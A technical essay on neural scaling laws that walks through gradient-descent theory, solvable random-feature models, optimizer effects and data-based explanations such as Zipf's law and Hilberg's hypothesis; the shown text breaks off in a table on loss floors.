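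The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speed-up, it is strange that OpenAI, which had similar tools, did not speed up again. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning. METR and nostalgebraist are both explaining scores on capability tests, which can rise while the pretraining loss stays the same, and neither explanation requires a steeper scaling law.

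## Why gradient descent can produce a power law

The successful forecasts of loss came from fitting curves without explaining their shape. Extending a curve by much more than four orders of magnitude requires an explanation, and gradient descent itself may be part of it. Mathematicians can solve some simple training problems exactly, and in many of these the loss falls as a power law whose exponent depends on two properties of the data.

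### What the textbook rates guarantee

The standard theory covers convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a single bowl. If the bowl's curvature has an upper limit, the excess loss under gradient descent falls at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, as language-model training does, has a slower guaranteed rate of 1/√t. Accelerated gradient descent, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, uses momentum from earlier steps and reaches 1/t².

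SGD is slower because of noise. For a constant learning rate η, Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, derive this limit on the excess loss of the averaged parameters:

R²/(2ηt) + ηG²/2

Here R is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, and G is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. A higher learning rate η shrinks the first term, because the parameters cover the distance sooner, but raises the second, because each step also follows the noise in its batch. The bound is lowest at η = R/(G√t), where it equals RG/√t.

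These rates are guarantees for the worst problem in a broad class, so they don't forecast the loss on any particular problem. For ordinary gradient descent, Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, write the guarantee as

excess loss ≤ λ_max·R²/t

where λ_max is the largest curvature. The exponent is 1 whatever the data. Measured exponents are much smaller, which looks like a contradiction, since a loss that falls more slowly than 1/t must eventually break the guarantee. But R² can be so large in a problem with many parameters that the right-hand side stays above the starting loss until long after training has finished. Kunstner and Bach call such bounds vacuous in high dimensions. To get a small exponent out of the theory, one has to assume something about the data.

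### From exponential decay to a power law

Suppose the loss is quadratic, so that its graph is a bowl whose vertical cross-sections are all parabolas. Rotating the axes then splits the problem into directions that do not affect each other.

1. Let x be the remaining error along direction k and λ_k the curvature there. The gradient is λ_k·x, so one step changes x to (1 − ηλ_k)x. After t steps the error has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−ηλ_k·t), and its contribution to the loss, which is proportional to x², by the square of that. Each direction therefore decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ_k.
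2. The learning rate cannot exceed 2/λ_1, or the error along the steepest direction would grow instead of shrinking. Nobody can hurry the slow directions by taking bigger steps.
3. Assume that the rates follow a power law, λ_k = k^(−a). Direction k then takes about k^a steps to learn. After t steps, gradient descent has learned the directions up to about k = t^(1/a) and has hardly started on the rest.
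4. Assume also that direction k holds a share of the initial loss proportional to k^(−b), with b above 1 so that the total is finite. The shares beyond direction k then add up to roughly k^(−(b−1)), apart from a constant factor.
5. Putting t^(1/a) in place of k gives a remaining loss proportional to t^(−(b−1)/a).

The total loss follows a power law because the directions converge one after another, each taking a little longer than the last and reducing the loss by a little less. No single direction follows a power law on its own.

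Model size enters in the same way. A model with room for only N directions can never learn the others, so its loss has a floor of order N^(−(b−1)) above the irreducible loss. The cost of training is C = N·t, leaving out constants such as the batch size. A developer who trains for much less than N^a steps leaves part of the model unused, and one who trains for much longer gains almost nothing. With t growing as N^a, compute grows as N^(a+1), and the best achievable loss falls as

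C^(−(b−1)/(a+1))

If a = 1.5 and b = 1.125, the exponent is 0.125/1.5 = 0.083 in steps, 0.125 in model size and 0.125/2.5 = 0.05 in compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured the same compute exponent for language. The number of directions learned grows as C^0.4 and the number of steps as C^0.6.

| Increase in compute | Directions learned | Training steps | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.5× | 4× | 0.89× |
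| 1,000× | 16× | 63× | 0.71× |
| 10^6× | 250× | 4,000× | 0.50× |
| 10^12× | 63,000× | 1.6 × 10^7× | 0.25× |

Extending the trend over twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would therefore require nearly five more orders of magnitude of directions, all following the same two power laws. The data has to contain those directions, because the mathematics of gradient descent does not supply them.

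The example also shows that the textbook guarantee is of little use here. The starting error along direction k grows slowly with k, so R² grows as N^1.375. For a model with a billion directions, the guaranteed loss stays above the starting loss for roughly the first 400 billion steps, while Kaplan and colleagues typically trained for 250,000 steps.

I chose these values of a and b to reproduce 0.05, but many other pairs would also work. The way compute is split between model size and data narrows the choice a little. In this model the best size grows as C^(1/(a+1)), so the equal split that the Chinchilla study recommended corresponds to a = 1, while Kaplan's older recommendation of C^0.73 would need a = 0.37. The irreducible loss also matters, because the derivation covers only the loss above it, whereas Kaplan's 0.05 came from a fit with no irreducible term. The corrected Chinchilla exponents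 (0.35 for size and 0.37 for data) instead give a = 0.95, b = 1.35 and a compute exponent of 0.18. The theory is compatible with both 0.05 and 0.18.

### When the directions run out

A sum of exponentials looks like a power law only while there are slower directions left to learn. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a quadratic problem cut off after N directions. The loss has the same three terms as the Chinchilla formula, with training steps in place of data. The term for steps follows a power law until about 1/λ_N steps, when the error in the slowest direction starts to shrink substantially. After that, the term decays exponentially.

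The change is abrupt. With a = 1.5 and b = 1.125, a model with 1,000 directions reaches the switch at about 32,000 steps. At about 3,200 steps, the loss it can still remove is about 11 percent of the loss that its size prevents it from ever removing. This ratio falls to 0.4 percent at 32,000 steps and to less than one part in 100 billion at 320,000. The faster decay means that the model has removed nearly all the loss it can, so the total loss goes flat.

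Building a larger model helps when a small one runs out of directions to learn, but not when the data contain only K directions. That limit would also be hard to see coming. The loss left after learning k directions is then proportional to k^(−(b−1)) − K^(−(b−1)). The second term is a constant, so the total loss still follows a power law, but one that approaches a floor lower than the true one. If K is a million and b is 1.125, the apparent floor is too low by about a fifth of the initial reducible loss. A forecaster would fit the curve well, extrapolate to a floor that no model can reach, and notice the mistake only within the last order of magnitude or two of training steps. A fit that needs no floor, like Kaplan's, is therefore weak evidence that the data contain infinitely many directions.

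### What solvable models add

The random-feature model is a closer approximation to real models, which do not learn one direction per parameter. It is a network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Training changes only the last layer, so the loss is still quadratic in the trained parameters, but each of the N features is a random mixture of many underlying directions.

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) solves this model and recovers the same exponents for steps, size and compute. It also shows that when the model trains repeatedly on the same P examples, the loss has a floor of order P^(−(b−1)), with the same exponent as for model size, and a gap between training and test loss opens gradually. Early in training, the penalty for finite model size falls as 1/N on every task. The exponent that depends on the task appears only later, so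 curves fitted to short runs can miss it.

They then measured the two power laws in a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, whose task was to tell animate objects from inanimate ones in a set of five million small images. Before training, the network's rates fell as k^(−2.0), and the part of the task left unexplained by the first k directions fell as k^(−0.15). So a is 2, b is 1.15, and the predicted compute exponent is 0.15/3 = 0.05. This matches Kaplan's figure by coincidence, since the task and the data are different. A linearised version of the network, in which the features stay fixed, followed the prediction closely. The normal version, whose features can change, improved considerably faster with compute.

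*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) added the noise of SGD with a constant learning rate. The loss then has up to four parts instead of two. One new part comes from this noise, and the other from the distortion that arises when random mixing spreads a little of each important direction across many slow ones. The values of a and b determine which parts matter, giving four main phases, two of which divide further.

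| Phase | What limits the loss at the best model size | Does SGD noise matter? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Number of parameters | No |
| II | Distorted features | No |
| III | Distorted features | Yes |
| IV | Number of parameters, or the noise itself | Yes |

The worked example falls in Phase I, where the simple derivation gives the right exponents. In Phase III, the compute exponent depends only on a, so the target's difficulty doesn't affect it. Over a large area of the map, including all of Phase III, the best model size grows as C^(1/2) regardless of a and b. This may help explain why Chinchilla's equal split works on different datasets.

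Paquette and colleagues also tested how soon an experiment would measure the exponents correctly. After a day on one A100, a powerful data-centre chip, the measured exponents were still drifting, even though the model is about as clean as a scaling experiment can be. About 1,000 parameters seem to be enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is acceptable. That error is small compared with the exponents they studied, which were often above 0.5, but it is as large as Kaplan's entire exponent.

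### Networks that change their features

The improvement in the normal ResNet led to a second model, in which the first layer also trains (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*). As this layer learns, it strengthens the features useful for the task, so the rates λ_k rise during training and the slow directions take less time to learn.

Feature learning changes the exponent only on hard tasks, meaning those where the exponent in steps, β = (b−1)/a, is below 1. On these tasks the exponent rises from β to 2β/(1+β), which is nearly double when β is small. On easier tasks, feature learning lowers the loss but does not change the exponent. The exponent of the floor set by model size stays the same in every case.

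In the worked example, the exponent in steps rises from 0.083 to 0.154, and the exponent in compute from 0.05 to 0.069. With the higher compute exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 23,000 times as much compute, instead of about a million times as much.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on four-layer networks that learned artificial functions of adjustable difficulty, and it predicted the exponents accurately. It also worked for handwritten digits. On the five million small images, the network followed the formula at first but later improved faster than predicted. Their model uses squared error and plain SGD, while language models use cross-entropy and more elaborate optimizers, so the figure of 0.069 is not a forecast for language. The experiments do show that the rates measured before training can predict the final exponent poorly, and that they can underestimate it.

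### Lowering the learning rate

In theory, lowering the learning rate over a run can change the exponent. A constant rate has to be low to limit the noise, and a low rate slows the learning of new directions. A schedule can start with a high rate and lower it later to reduce the noise. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) derives the best schedule for a model with random noise in the training labels. When a is larger than b, the best schedule holds the highest stable rate for most of the run and then lowers it quickly, and the decrease takes up a smaller share of the run as runs get longer. Many laboratories had already arrived at similar schedules by trial and error.

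In one of their simulations, the best schedule raised the exponent for the number of steps from 0.33 to 0.50. With the exponents of the worked example, the gain is much smaller, from (b−1)/(a+b−1) = 0.077 with the best constant rate to 0.083 with the best schedule. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for compute that also give a small gain, from 0.048 with a constant rate to 0.050 with a schedule that ends in a rapid decay. The gains are small because the unlearned directions account for so much of the loss that removing noise barely changes the exponent.

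However, language models may not belong in this regime. Bordelon and Mori found that ResNets behaved as the theory predicts for a > b. In small transformers trained on web text, the best learning rate kept changing with the length of the run even when the rate decayed at the end, as the theory predicts for b > a. The worked example has a > b, so it reproduces the compute exponent of a language model but probably not the rest of its training behaviour.

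### Data that follow Zipf's law

Most of these models assume that a is above 1, but for word frequencies a is about 1. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. Kunstner and Bach studied a simple language model that predicts each token from the one before it, using squared error. Its learning rates λ_k are the token frequencies, because gradient descent can learn about a token only when it appears. Each token's share of the loss is also proportional to 1/k, so a and b are both 1.

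The derivation then gives an exponent of zero, and the loss falls only logarithmically. Gradient descent needs about d^(1−ε) steps to bring the reducible loss down to a fraction ε of its starting value, where d is the vocabulary size. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, halving the reducible loss takes about 220 steps and removing 90 percent of it takes about 17,000, ignoring constant factors. When ε is small, the number of steps is therefore almost proportional to the vocabulary size.

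Sign descent needs far fewer steps than gradient descent because it uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, so the parameters for rare words move as fast as those for common ones. Kunstner and Bach treat it as a stand-in for Adam, the optimizer behind most language models. Its step count grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size, which makes it about 100 times faster than gradient descent at common vocabulary sizes. Counts from real web text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens agreed well with the predictions for both methods. But when word frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law predicts, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

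### Can a better optimizer change the exponent?

A better optimizer could save a fixed share of the compute or make the scaling line steeper, and the quadratic model allows both. In t steps, for example, acceleration can reach directions with rates as low as about 1/t² instead of 1/t, which would double the exponent in steps from 0.083 to 0.167. (Volkova and colleagues' formula, which adds 1 to the ordinary exponent, cannot hold for exponents this small, because no method can reach slower directions with t gradients.) The doubling assumes exact gradients, and noise in the batches can destroy the benefit. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) proves that momentum adjusted to the model's size still improves the exponent in a random-feature model with noisy batches. In the same model, Adam appeared to have the same scaling law as plain SGD.

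The amount of data also limits how far the loss can fall, whatever the optimizer. An ideal optimizer would learn all directions at the same speed, but training on P examples with fixed features would still leave a loss of order P^(−(b−1)). Data would then have to grow in proportion to model size, so the compute exponent in the worked example would rise only from 0.05 to 0.125/2, or 0.0625.

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In its random-feature experiments, the exponent in model size was 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for an optimizer that evens out the rates. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps at every model size, while the other method solved the problem directly. The rates in these experiments fall as k^(−2), so 2,000 steps are enough to learn only about 45 directions, and the models in the fit had 200 to 5,000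 parameters. Gradient descent probably didn't run long enough for the larger models to reach the loss their size allows, so I think much of the gap reflects unfinished training. Ramani and Jain also caution that the gain may shrink in large language models.

Results from language models mostly support a fixed saving, as the nearly equal exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* suggested. Volkova and colleagues compared AdamW, a standard version of Adam, with four newer optimizers in more than 250 training runs on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. When they fitted a separate scaling law to each optimizer, the exponents for data ranged from 0.24 to 0.38. But these fits were unstable, because a change in an exponent can offset a change in the constant in front of it. For AdamW, one constant came out as 4,966 ± 4,612.

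They got better forecasts by giving all the optimizers the same exponents and letting each one multiply the effective amount of data by its own factor. When fitted to models with fewer than a billion parameters, this version predicted the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error. The optimizer SOAP did as well as AdamW would with 2.6 times the data in one family of models and 1.75 times in another. For Muon, a newer favourite, the factors were 2.1 and 1.4. None of the optimizers changed the model's effective size much.

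The same instability explains why *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) forecasts that Muon, the better optimizer in small models, will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The forecast comes from separate fits for the two optimizers, which gave different exponents. At that size and 20 tokens per parameter, the formulas give losses of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. The typical errors of the fits are 0.003 and 0.005, so the predicted crossing is well within the noise. Ramani and Jain do cite a measured decline in the same study, where the speed-up from newer optimizers fell from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. If that continued, it would mean that the newer optimizers have slightly worse exponents, or that researchers tuned them less well at larger sizes.

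### A power law without power-law data

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) studies a different explanation, which doesn't require a power law in the data. In this explanation, the power law comes from the softmax, the last operation in a language model, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. A softmax can give a token a probability of 1 only if the scores are infinitely large. So if the correct answer is always certain, the weights must keep growing, and they grow more and more slowly.

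Let w be the overall size of the weights. Once the weights point in the right direction, the remaining loss is proportional to 1/w, so its slope with respect to w is proportional to 1/w². Gradient descent increases w at a rate proportional to the size of this slope. As a result, w³ grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss falls as t^(−1/3).

Lee and colleagues trained a single softmax layer with 128 possible answers on random inputs. Plain SGD followed the predicted curve. Adam did not, because it made the weights grow faster but left them pointing in slightly the wrong direction, and this error in direction shrank very slowly. With the best learning rate for each amount of data, however, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimizers. Tests of seven optimizers were also consistent with an exponent of one third. Tuning and better optimizers changed the constant in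 front of the power law, which agrees with the results of Volkova and colleagues on real language models.

One third is close to the data exponents from the Chinchilla study, 0.28 as published and 0.37 after correction, which is impressive for a theory with no adjustable exponent. The theory does not yet explain how loss depends on model size, so it gives no exponent for compute. The experiment also used answers that were always certain, whereas the next token in real text is often unpredictable. That unpredictability limits how large the weights should grow, so this power law would end too, though not because of a shortage of directions.

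### Two objections to the quadratic model

The loss of a real network is not quadratic. It has many valleys, and its curvature changes as the parameters move. Bu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless soon starts to behave as if the problem were convex. They fitted the convex bound for SGD to the first half of the training of several networks, including a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and used it to predict the second half. The bound explained at least 95 percent of the variation in nearly every case, including with AdamW and Muon, which the theory does not cover. Li and colleagues similarly fitted their formula for the whole course of training to language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters.

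This is good evidence that simple theories can describe a training run, but weaker evidence for any particular exponent. Bu and colleagues fixed the exponent on the number of steps at 0.5, far from the 0.083 in the worked example, and fitting the floor and constants to each run can hide such a difference. A convex problem also may not have a fixed list of rates, and the feature-learning experiments show that the rates change in real networks.

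A more serious problem is circularity, since the derivation assumes two power laws in order to produce a third. It is still useful because it replaces an unexplained curve with two quantities that one can measure separately, before any long training run. The ResNet experiment did this, and the prediction was right for the linearised network but too pessimistic for the normal one. None of the studies discussed here makes the same measurement for a large language model and then predicts its compute exponent. Until one does, the quadratic model shows only how gradient descent could produce the observed power law. It leaves open why real data should have such a spectrum and how far the spectrum extends.

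## What in the data makes the curve a power law, and where it must end

The quadratic model of gradient descent requires a long list of things to learn, each rarer or smaller than the one before. Researchers disagree about where this list comes from, and some think a power law doesn't require one. Their explanations imply different points at which the law ends. All of them leave an irreducible loss, so the total loss must flatten even if the law never fails.

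### Cells on a surface

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) explains the power law through geometry. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but natural photographs fill very little of that space. They lie near a curved surface, or manifold, whose intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent ways to move along it. The network has to learn a smooth function on this surface, such as the probability that a picture shows a dog.

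1. Suppose that a network with N parameters cuts the surface into N cells with sides of length s. Then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d).
2. Networks built from ReLUs, a common and very simple type of unit, make a straight-line approximation within each cell. A straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
3. The squared error is therefore proportional to s⁴. So is the reducible part of the cross-entropy, which grows as the square of small errors in the probabilities.
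4. The reducible loss then falls as N^(−4/d).

Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 in model size for language, which implies that d is about 53. Halving the width of the cells would then take 2^53, or about 10^16, times as many parameters. Over the six orders of magnitude of model size in their study, the cells would have narrowed by only about a quarter. Such a small change in resolution would help explain why the power law has held for so long.

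To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate a random "teacher" network that computed functions of 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring data points inside the trained students, and it was close to 4/α. When they changed the loss to the error raised to a power p, the exponent became 2p/d, as predicted. When the teacher added a function of three inputs to a function of six, only the six-input function determined the exponent, as if the students had learned the two functions separately. Small image classifiers also fitted the theory fairly well.

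Language models did not fit the theory as well. The measured dimension inside a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was above 90, instead of the 53 expected if the exponent were 4/d. The theory allows the exponent to exceed 4/d if the function has a simple structure, but it then permits any exponent above 0.044, which is hardly a prediction. The method for measuring d is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens the dimension was only about 7, so text may not have one value of d. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

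On this account, the law ends when the remaining gains are too small to distinguish from the noise in the data, and a higher dimension d postpones that point. If the reducible loss has to fall tenfold first, the model must grow by a factor of 10^(d/4), which is about 300 for d = 10 and more than 10^12 for d = 50. Sharma and Kaplan also mention that the surface might be shaped like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. Small models can improve without dividing up the thin directions, but a large enough model can improve further only by dividing those too. If d rose from 53 to 90 at that point, the exponent would fall from 0.076 to 0.044. This bend might not be predictable from the losses of smaller models.

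### Skills in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from separate skills instead of a smooth surface. Its authors assume that a model learns facts and skills in indivisible units, or "quanta", such as the ability to continue a numbered list, and that the k-th most useful skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rest, whose shares add up to roughly n^(−α). This is the earlier derivation from a spectrum, with frequency of use setting both how fast a model learns a skill and how much loss the skill removes.

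If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the exponent in model size is α. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the exponent in data is α/(1+α). The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the model-size exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Chinchilla's published exponents, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, are in the predicted order, but the corrected values of 0.35 and 0.37 are not.

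Michaud and colleagues first tried an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 binary digits added up to an odd number. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and these steps averaged out to a smooth power law in the total loss. The mechanism can therefore work when the data have this structure.

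Language models are harder to test, because nobody has a list of their skills. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model from the open Pythia series predicted confidently. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that these tokens depend on the same skill. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The loss of the Pythia models implied that group sizes should fall with an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss takes about 30 million times as many parameters if α is 0.04, and about five times as many if it is 0.44.

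The fit to the Pythia losses also left out the floor and the largest model, which did not follow the trend. Barkeshli and colleagues added a floor and found that the exponent nearly doubled, which brings the expected slope closer to the measured one. A more basic problem is that the loss on most tokens falls gradually across several model sizes. This could mean that many small skills contribute to each prediction, or that learning doesn't come in indivisible units. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption of indivisible units is probably their riskiest.

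Long tails also occur outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that board positions follow Zipf's law in games of Connect Four and Pentago played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. The scaling curve's power law has to end when there are no more skills to learn, which happens after 500 in the artificial task, but nobody knows how many skills there are in language.

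### Why the world might have a long tail

Beren Millidge, who listed the conditions for smooth scaling, has also tried to explain why natural data have this structure. Millidge sees scaling laws as mainly a property of the data. Once the architecture, optimizer and objective no longer limit learning, the loss curve shows how much structure remains at each level of rarity.

Millidge began with the spectrum of the data's covariance matrix, which lists how much of the variation lies along each direction. In natural text and images, this spectrum falls roughly as a power law. Millidge later decided that this was not enough to explain the curve. A dataset of flips from many coins, whose chances of landing heads range from one half down to one in a million, shows why. Its outcomes vary widely in how surprising they are, and its statistics can look like Zipf's law, but a model has nothing left to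 learn once it has estimated each coin's bias. The information that helps with prediction must also follow a power law.

Hierarchies could produce such information. A book has a theme, chapters, paragraphs and sentences, and living things divide into kingdoms, phyla and eventually species. Suppose that each level of a hierarchy has B times as many distinctions as the level above, and that together they hold r times as much predictive information. Learning the first k distinctions takes a model down about log k / log B levels. The information left to learn is then proportional to

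r^(log k / log B) = k^(−α), with α = −log r / log B

If B is 10 and α is 0.076, then r is 0.84, so each level holds 16 percent less information than the one above it, spread over ten times as many distinctions.

If r were far below 1, a simple program would soon learn nearly everything. If r were above 1, most of the information would lie in details too fine for any model to reach, and the world would look like noise. Millidge expects r to stay close to 1, because combinations of more features are individually rarer but more numerous, and the two effects roughly cancel. But "close to 1" is too vague to predict an exponent. With B = 10, the exponent is 0.046 if r is 0.9 and 0.155 if r is 0.7.

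A mixture of sources can also fill gaps in the tail. Chemistry textbooks, photographs of dogs and podcasts each have structure over a limited range, and share little of it. This might explain why scaling laws first appeared on almost uncurated web text. It is also a reason to be careful with synthetic data, which can look complicated even when a simple program generates it. Millidge expects the law to last as long as the world is much more complex than the model. It would end when the data had no finer structure left, or when the model could no longer pick out the faint patterns that remained.

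### Power laws without a long tail

In January 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues reported that loss can follow power laws even when the data has no long tail. They made a random graph of about 8,000 nodes joined by about 50,000 links, and treated each node as a token. A program generated sequences by walking from node to node, with an equal chance of following each link from the current node. Each node had about 13 neighbours, and no node was much more common than the others. When two-layer transformers learned to predict the next node, their loss followed power laws above a floor.

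The researchers then made the data more like language, first by generating sequences from the frequencies of token pairs in web text, and then by generating them with small transformers trained on web text.

| Training data | Exponent in model size | Exponent in data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
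| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents mostly fall as the data become more complex. The exponent in model size is the same for real text as for text from the two-layer transformer, though it was 0.35 for real text in a different set-up.

Sampling error explains part of the result. When probabilities are estimated by counting, the errors shrink as 1/√D. The reducible loss depends on the square of these errors, so it falls as 1/D even if the data have no long tail. But the random walk gave an exponent of 0.75, not 1, and sampling error doesn't explain the effect of model size. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may find good solutions more easily in larger models. Power laws might also develop inside the network even when the data have none.

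The small exponents for language may still come from a long tail. But the graph in the random-walk experiments has only about 100,000 transitions to learn, so a clean power law is not evidence that the data contain endless structure. Those experiments were small and needed careful tuning, and the fitted exponents changed with the range of points included.

### Exponents from the network itself

Yizhou Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that the exponents come mostly from the design of the network. A transformer of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers and has to fit many more than m features into that space, which is called superposition. The features overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m. The layers mostly make similar small corrections, and averaging over ℓ of them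 leaves an error proportional to 1/ℓ. The softmax gives the loss an exponent of one third in training time, a result that Liu derived in 2026 with Ziming Liu, Cengiz Pehlevan and Jeff Gore.

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as m³, so the loss terms for width and depth both fall as N^(−1/3). The loss term for data also has an exponent of 1/3. Model size and data should therefore grow equally fast as compute C increases, and the reducible loss should fall as C^(−1/6). The predicted exponent of 0.167 lies between the Chinchilla values of 0.154 as published and 0.178 after correction, which is impressive for a theory that does not fit its exponents to the data.

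Fitting the formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs gave exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth estimate is imprecise but excludes a rival theory that predicts an exponent of 3. The data exponent is about three standard errors below one third. Liu attributes this to the models' different learning rates, which made the amount of data an inexact measure of training time.

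According to Liu, none of the three terms levels off at any finite scale, and only a new architecture can improve the exponents. In the best case Liu foresees, the compute exponent would rise from 1/6 to 1/2, so halving the reducible loss would take 4 times as much compute instead of 64. But the width term assumes that features greatly outnumber dimensions. If models became wide enough to give each feature its own direction, the interference would disappear and that part of the loss would fall faster than a power law.

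How far the law can be extrapolated depends heavily on the source of the exponent. If the exponent comes from the data, the law lasts only as long as the tail does, and developers can change the exponent by choosing different data. If it comes from the network, the law could continue even after the tail ended. A long record would then be good evidence about larger versions of the same architecture but poor evidence about its successors. Liu also concludes that progress depends more on the number of training steps than on the amount of new text, if the data are good and varied enough.

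The experiments so far suggest that both the data and the network affect the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues got very different exponents by changing the data while keeping the same type of network. The random-walk results are compatible with Liu's theory, because its law for training time applies only when the next token is nearly certain, and in the random walks the next token is one of 13 equally likely nodes. Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs on the same task.

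*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) allows for both influences. If the frequencies of patterns fall as k^(−b) and a model can hold about N^γ patterns, the exponent in model size is γ(b − 1). The data determine b, and the architecture determines γ, which is at most 1. The paper assumes infinitely many patterns, so its formula cannot show where the law ends.

### The entropy of text

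For a language model, the floor E is the entropy of the text, the average uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated it for English by showing a person the preceding text and counting the guesses they needed to get each next letter right. With 100 letters of context, the results put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If the next character were equally likely to be any of the 26 letters or a space, the entropy would be 4.75 bits.

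At about four characters per token, Shannon's range is 1.7 to 3.6 nats per token. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.94 is near the bottom of that range, though it was measured on different text. The upper limit is more trustworthy than the lower, because an ideal predictor must do at least as well as any real one. The lower limit holds only if the guesser tries the letters in the best possible order. Better models keep lowering the upper limit, but we can't prove from any model's loss that a better predictor is impossible.

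The loss floor may not have a single correct value. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no true probability distribution generates it. They estimated a floor of 3.18 nats for educational web text, and another of their fits gave 2.80. Both are far above Chinchilla's floor of 1.82, but they come from different text and from very small models with a context of at most 100 tokens.

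Around 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's results and proposed that the uncertainty keeps falling as the context gets longer. In its modern form, Hilberg's hypothesis is that a passage of t tokens has a total entropy of about

H(t) = h·t + A·t^β

where h is the uncertainty per token that never goes away, and β is between 0 and 1. The second term covers things that a reader can learn along the way, such as names and facts. After t tokens, the uncertainty about the next one is h + Aβ·t^(−(1−β)). The part above h is a power law in the amount of text read, with an exponent of 1 − β.

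*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) shows how Zipf's law can produce this behaviour. In its simplest example, each token names a fact and gives a yes-or-no answer about it. A reader cannot predict the answer the first time a fact comes up, but can every time after that. If the facts follow Zipf's law, new ones keep appearing, but more and more rarely, as new words do in a long book, so the reader's error shrinks as a power law and never reaches zero.

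Hilberg estimated β at 0.5 from contexts of no more than 100 letters. Later researchers ran a compression program on much larger collections of text and got about 0.8 in many languages. Dębowski proves that, under certain assumptions, the exponent in data cannot exceed 1 − β and the exponent in model size cannot exceed (1 − β)/β. If β is 0.8, these limits are 0.2 and 0.25. The exponents from Kaplan and colleagues are well below both limits, but Chinchilla's corrected exponents of 0.37 and 0.35 exceed them, and would fit within the limits only if β were 0.63 or less.

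The compression program may be too weak a predictor to measure β accurately, or Chinchilla's fitted floor may be too high, which would make its fitted exponents too steep. Dębowski's limits also apply to the hardest test text, while developers measure average loss. Hilberg's hypothesis doesn't determine the floor, since the formula works for any value of h, and one version of it sets h to zero.

### The far end of the curve

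The loss falls at a rate of about 2.3·α·(L − E) per order of magnitude of compute, so a lower floor E with a smaller exponent α can give the same slope. All three rows of the table start with the same slope at a loss of 1.98 nats, roughly what the corrected Chinchilla formula gives at Chinchilla's compute.

| Floor | Exponent | Loss now | 1 more order | 4 more | 8 more | 24 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
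| 1.82 | 0.178 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
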